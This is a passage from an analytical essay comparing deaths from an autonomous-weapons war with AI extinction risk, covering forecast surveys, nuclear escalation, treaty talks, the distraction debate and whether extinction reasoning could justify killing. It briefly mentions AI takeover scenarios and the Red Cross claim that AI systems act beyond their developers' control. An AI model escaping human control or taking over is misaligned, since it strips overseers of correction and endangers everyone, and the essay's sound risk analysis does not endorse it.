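| 100 percentage points | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 1.7 billion |
| 5 percentage points | 1 in 550,000 | 1 in 34 million | 1 in 33 billion |
| 0.1 percentage points | 1 in 27 million | 1 in 1.7 billion | 1 in 1.7 trillion |

The middle row would fit a peace effort that halves a 10 percent probability of war. If the money buys a ban on the weapons instead, the gain may be smaller, because the armies could still fight with artillery. If three quarters of the victims would have died anyway, even a ban that was certain to work would save only 75,000 people, and the break-even point would fall to one in 109,000.

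Spending on extinction risk might not reach even these low thresholds. If the risk of extinction is 5 percent and a programme removes one ten-thousandth of that risk, it saves 41,000 lives on average, counting only people now alive. The peace effort in the middle row saves 15,000. If the programme removes only one millionth of the risk, it saves 410, and the peace effort saves more than 30 times as many. Nobody has evidence that could show in advance which of these two reductions a programme would achieve.

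If the risk were 25 percent rather than 5 percent, the benefit would be five times as large, but this is small compared with the hundredfold difference between the two programmes. So for someone who counts only people now alive, the result depends mostly on how much of the risk the money can remove. Giving future people full weight multiplies the value of either programme by about 61,000, enough to reverse the verdict on the weaker one. The same weighting adds nothing to the value of a programme that has no effect, and if a programme accidentally raises the risk, it multiplies the harm by about 61,000.

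### How far to trust the probabilities

In a survey published in 2018, machine learning researchers gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance that human-level AI leads to outcomes such as human extinction. This estimate is much quoted, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025) still cite it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which is a vaguer outcome than human extinction.

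*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) disputes two other works from 2025, *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo and colleagues and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Soares. El Louadi reads both as claiming that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. That claim is broader than extinction, because obsolete people would still be alive.

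Some estimates are much lower. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, forecasters with strong records on other questions gave a median of 0.38 percent for extinction by AI before 2100, while specialists gave 3 percent. Even 0.38 percent is about a hundred times the break-even figure of one in 27,000, so a measure that removed a hundredth of that risk would save about as many lives on average as preventing the war for certain.

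The public seems to set a far higher bar. Americans told Coleman and colleagues that the risk of extinction would have to reach 20 percent to be society's top priority, which is about 5,500 times the break-even figure. Their threshold is a level of risk, whereas the break-even figure is a reduction in risk, and a top priority must outrank every other cause, not just one war. But someone who counted deaths and thought the risk could be removed would be unlikely to wait for it to reach 20 percent.

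None of these probabilities can be checked against a track record, the way a weather forecaster who says "30 percent" on a thousand days can check whether it rained on about three hundred of them. The answers also depend heavily on how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute found that members of the public who answered in percentages gave a median of 5 percent for human extinction by 2100, from any cause. Others, who first saw examples of rare events and answered in odds, gave about one in 15 million.

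Forecasters may also have different events in mind when they give a p(doom). In an online discussion of AI risk, one commenter objected to the assumption that an AI takeover would kill everyone. Another thought that a superintelligence with access to the whole solar system would be foolish to destroy the only known biosphere for its atoms. If half of a p(doom) comes from takeovers that leave most people alive, the expected number of deaths is roughly half what it would be if all of it came from extinction.

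The war's probability is also uncertain, though less so. Several wars since 1945 have had death tolls of this size, probably including the war in Ukraine. Nobody knows how often autonomous weapons will cause most of the deaths in such a war, or how many of those wars a treaty would prevent.

### Whether the war could lead to something worse

The calculation so far treats the war and extinction as separate events, but Anthony Aguirre thinks they are connected. He wrote a post for effective altruists who doubted that autonomous weapons were important, and one of his main arguments was that the weapons could help start a nuclear war.

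An army wants to know how its own weapons will behave, but in a fight between autonomous weapons, the enemy can exploit predictable behaviour. Designers therefore have a reason to make the weapons less predictable. Machines on both sides may then react to each other in ways nobody foresaw, and too fast for anyone to step in. A commander who slows them down to allow time for a human decision risks losing the battle.

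Aguirre assumed that a large nuclear war would kill between 1 and 7 billion people in its first year, and quoted estimates of 0.5 to 20 percent for its probability over the next few decades. If autonomous weapons raised that probability by a tenth of its value, the expected number of additional deaths would be between 500,000 and about 150 million. Even the low estimate exceeds the death toll of the war in the running example.

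He weighed this against the soldiers the machines might save. Suppose machines replace *N* soldiers who would have died, but raise the probability of a nuclear war that kills *M* people by *e*. Using the machines saves lives on average only if *N* is greater than *e* × *M*. (The post mistakenly multiplies *e* by *M* − *N*, but this hardly affects the argument.) If *N* is 50,000 and *M* is 4 billion, raising the probability of war by one in 80,000 cancels the gain.

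A commenter who had defended autonomous weapons in earlier posts replied that the middle of Aguirre's ranges implied about 40 million deaths, far below the top figure. About 87,000 people a year were then dying in conflicts involving states. If automation cut those deaths by a quarter, it would save about 650,000 lives over thirty years. The commenter conceded that a 10 percent rise in the danger of nuclear war would outweigh that benefit, but thought 10 percent was too pessimistic.

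It would have to be far too pessimistic. On the commenter's figures, a relative rise of about 0.16 percent in the probability of nuclear war, from 10 percent to 10.016 percent, is enough to cancel the 650,000 lives. No one can estimate a weapon's effect on that risk so precisely.

The commenter's better argument was that autonomous weapons might make escalation less likely. Leaders may feel less pressure to retaliate when the first clash destroys machines and kills nobody. Something like this happened in June 2019, when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing perhaps 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The commenter also saw a tension in the claim that leaders will think the weapons safe to use even though they make escalation more likely. Aguirre could answer that leaders often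 misjudge such dangers, but the incident with Iran suggests that the weapons could make escalation either more or less likely.

Maas, Matteucci and Cooke see a significantly higher risk of global catastrophe from military AI used in or around nuclear weapons and their command systems than from swarms of autonomous weapons. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least a million people across several regions within a few years. They doubt that swarms will cause one in the near term, because swarms would cost too much, and factories could make too few of them, to compete with existing means of mass destruction. If this assessment is right, a treaty on autonomous weapons could succeed and still leave the greater danger in place, because it wouldn't cover software that warns a president of incoming missiles but doesn't select or attack targets.

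A nuclear war would also have to kill everyone to count as extinction. If autonomous weapons raise the probability of nuclear war from 10 to 11 percent, and such a war has at most a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, which is Ladish's ceiling, then the weapons add at most one in 10,000 to the risk of extinction, or 820,000 deaths on average. That is more than the war itself kills, but only about a fiftieth of the 40 million deaths expected from the nuclear war in any case. Aguirre's argument is therefore strongest as an argument about very large wars, and it should persuade people who have no particular interest in extinction.

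Near-term AI could contribute to existential catastrophe in less direct ways. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how existing systems might increase the risk from sources that researchers had already identified, or help people to reduce it. In a reply to Aguirre, another commenter worried that autonomous weapons could let a dictator survive without popular support, and so help to make a worldwide tyranny permanent. The commenter thought this was perhaps one of the weapons' most troubling consequences, but added that anyone who agreed might do better to work on surveillance or global governance.

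### An early test of controlling AI

Aguirre's other link is political. He argued that governments would have to develop the institutions and habits needed to agree on limits for AI far more capable than people. Autonomous weapons raise several of the same problems, including an arms race, secrecy, and machines that behave in ways their operators did not intend. He considered them the easiest opportunity for rival military powers to practise cooperation, because most AI researchers oppose an arms race in them and the public dislikes them. The international bodies that deal with civilian AI usually avoid military questions to make agreement easier, so they get little practice on the hardest part of the problem.

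The sceptical commenter doubted nearly every step. They argued that defence companies and worries about national security could create powerful support for the weapons, especially once the weapons proved useful in battle. An agreement on civilian AI or supercomputing seemed easier to reach. The commenter also wondered whether anybody had learned much about controlling advanced AI from the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines. People might even draw the wrong lesson from a complete ban, since the aim with advanced AI is to develop it safely rather than ban it.

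Aguirre answered that an agreement on an easy subject would prove little, because governments need to show they can agree on something their armed forces care about. He added that hardly anybody wanted to ban every kind of autonomous weapon, so engineers could still learn from defensive and non-lethal systems. He preferred a comparison with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

That comparison is apt but not altogether encouraging. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a huge secret programme to develop biological weapons, and the treaty had no inspectors to catch it. Code is easier to hide than a laboratory. A software update could turn a drone that needs a pilot's approval for each strike into an autonomous weapon, and an inspector looking at the drone might see no difference.

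The diplomacy since then has gone much as the commenter feared. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted negotiations on binding rules to be under way by 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting them at November's conference in Geneva, but the proposal failed. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that governments had settled for talking "for the 14th year" while the weapons enabled atrocities.

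Some humanitarian organisations now link autonomous weapons to advanced AI themselves. After the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross said that AI systems were proving able to act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them, and that this made the need for clear rules on weapons more urgent, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026). A week earlier, Verity Coyle had spoken of the "existential dangers" of autonomous weapons in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), though the dangers described there are mostly unlawful killing and the loss of accountability.

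If this was the easiest case, the prospects for the harder one are poor. But a few opponents could block the Geneva talks, whereas an agreement on advanced AI might need only the few countries able to build it. Those countries would also have a stronger motive to agree, because a government may expect to win a drone war but can't benefit from human extinction.

If a treaty on autonomous weapons set a precedent that made later agreements more likely, and so lowered the risk of extinction by the break-even figure of one in 27,000, that effect alone would be as valuable as preventing the war. Nobody can show whether a treaty would have this effect.

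### Whether extinction crowds out nearer harms

Critics such as Meredith Whittaker say that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from harms AI is already causing. If they are right, calling 300,000 deaths moderate could lead fewer people to work on preventing them, even if the comparison with extinction is sound.

Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, looked for evidence of this at the end of 2023. Talk of extinction had surged that spring after the release of GPT-4, so he compared the periods before and after. President Biden's executive order on AI that October still dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. (President Trump revoked it in January 2025.) Critics who focused on present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before, and foundations kept funding their organisations. The main evidence on the other side was the British government's AI Safety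 Summit, where three of the four discussions of risk were about extinction or related dangers.

He also used a simple statistical model of Google searches. When interest in extinction rose by one standard deviation, interest in copyright fell by 0.3, but interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems, rose by 0.3. For most other topics he could not distinguish the effect from zero. Searches for "lethal autonomous weapons" had increased since the spring. Grunewald admitted that his model left out likely influences on both kinds of search, and he thought each piece of evidence was weak by itself. He disclosed that he was closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics.

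Autonomous weapons are an awkward example for both sides. As Grunewald noted, the critics who concentrate on present harms give them little attention, while the Future of Life Institute, which worries about extinction and is among those accused of distracting from present harms, has campaigned against them for years.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would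 be consistent across topics.

As expected, the headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms even rose by 0.18 points. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

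One result did suggest that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the large number of hypotheses, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (adjusted *p* = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been chance. This failure to replicate is a good reason to give the earlier result less weight, but not to ignore it.

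The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further than this evidence allows in saying that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a statement from the University of Zurich, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of present problems. Participants rated each harm separately, minutes after reading a few headlines, and could express concern about one without giving up concern about another. But a minister with one bill to introduce, or a foundation with one grant to award, has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between individual concern and institutional choices. On this reading, the experiments count against a simple effect on individuals but don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

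Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action, and that people worry more when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, these warnings probably don't draw much public attention away from other problems. Distraction is more plausible within a small movement with a fixed budget, where a researcher who works on one risk has less time for others.

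Grunewald came to think that the argument about distraction drew attention away from the underlying disagreement, which is about the size of the risks. If people agreed on that, they would mostly agree on how to divide their attention. While they disagree, counting followers is unlikely to settle anything.

### Killing people to lower the risk

More disturbingly, a low break-even point could be used to justify killing. If lowering the risk of extinction by one in 27,000 is worth as much as saving 300,000 people, it might also seem worth killing 300,000 people to lower the risk by that much.

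A short post on a forum for effective altruists considers a much larger version, a nuclear war fought to stop advanced AI. The writer thinks a longtermist should regard a 5 percent risk of extinction as much worse than the certain killing of 5 percent of humanity, or 410 million people, while someone concerned only with the present should regard them as equally bad. The writer expects the two views to lead to different choices when the risk from AI is between about 0.001 and 10 percent, and leans towards avoiding nuclear war when the risk is fairly small. The writer also points out that real proposals would create a risk of nuclear war rather than make it certain.

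Eliezer Yudkowsky made such a proposal in a 2023 essay for *Time*. He wanted governments to ban large AI training runs and to bomb data centres if necessary to enforce the ban. He wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to enforce it. He was describing what states should do under an agreement, not encouraging anyone to attack an AI company.

Ignoring future people only changes how large a reduction in extinction risk would justify killing people, though the post makes longtermism look like the source of the problem. If a 5 percent risk of extinction is exactly as bad as killing 5 percent of humanity, then removing a 6 percent risk would justify the killing. With Sagan's future people at full weight, the reduction needed to justify starting the war with autonomous weapons falls from one in 27,000 to one in 1.7 billion. Both calculations make the mistake of treating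 the people somebody kills as no different from any other deaths.

The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer warned about this kind of reasoning in *The Hinge of History* (2021). He argued that seeing present problems through the lens of existential risk can shrink them "to almost nothing" while justifying almost anything that helps humanity survive. He credited the point to Torres, who attacked these ideas in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021). Singer recalled that Lenin and Stalin had justified their crimes by appealing to a communist future, and the Nazis by appealing to a thousand-year Reich. He did not accuse anyone now writing about extinction of wanting atrocities, but he pointed out that Marx had not foreseen a reign of terror in his name.

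Effective altruists who discussed the article thought the argument proved too much. One said that critics could have used it against Singer's own work on animals, since someone convinced that billions of animals are suffering might also decide that terrible measures were justified. Any morality that ranks problems by importance is open to this abuse. Another replied that a dangerous idea may still be true, and that anyone who weighs the consequences of spreading an idea should also weigh the consequences of comparing it to Nazism. These are fair answers to anyone who thinks Singer refuted longtermism, but they don't undermine his warning about what people might do with it.

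Moral constraints offer firmer protection because they forbid certain acts even when those acts would lead to a better outcome. A person can rank extinction as far worse than the war and still refuse to start the war to prevent it. One participant in the discussion thought strong constraints would rule out atrocities on principle, whereas a utilitarian can reject them only for their expected results. Someone objected that failing to act can also be an atrocity, as when rich countries did not intervene in the Rwandan genocide. The reply was that a person can have a duty to prevent atrocities and a stronger duty not to commit one, even to stop something worse.

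Many people might reluctantly abandon the constraint if killing 300,000 people were certain to save everyone else and nothing else could. But nobody is likely to face that choice. The deaths would be nearly certain, while the benefit would depend on estimates that differ between forecasters by a factor of hundreds. A war fought to stop AI could also frighten governments into building military AI faster, raising the risk it was meant to lower. Anyone who thinks the killing is worth it also has a reason for doubt, because people have often been sincerely convinced of that and wrong.

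Singer preferred measures that also help people who are alive now or soon will be. He argued that helping people escape poverty and get an education is about as likely as anything else to improve humanity's prospects if this is a critical time, and will have done good even if it isn't. An article from the Prindle Institute (2022) uses similar reasoning to answer the charge that longtermism leads to fanaticism. The far future is so hard to predict that building fairer societies now may be the best way to help the people who will live in it, because they will be better able to deal with whatever crises come.

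One reader of Singer's article found it extremely unlikely that the best way to prevent extinction is also the best way to fight poverty. Research aimed directly at making AI safe should reduce the danger from AI more than building schools does, unless the research achieves nothing. Singer gave no argument to the contrary. His advice still works as a limit on acceptable methods, even if it is a poor guide to the most effective one. It permits safety research and a treaty on autonomous weapons but rules out starting a war.
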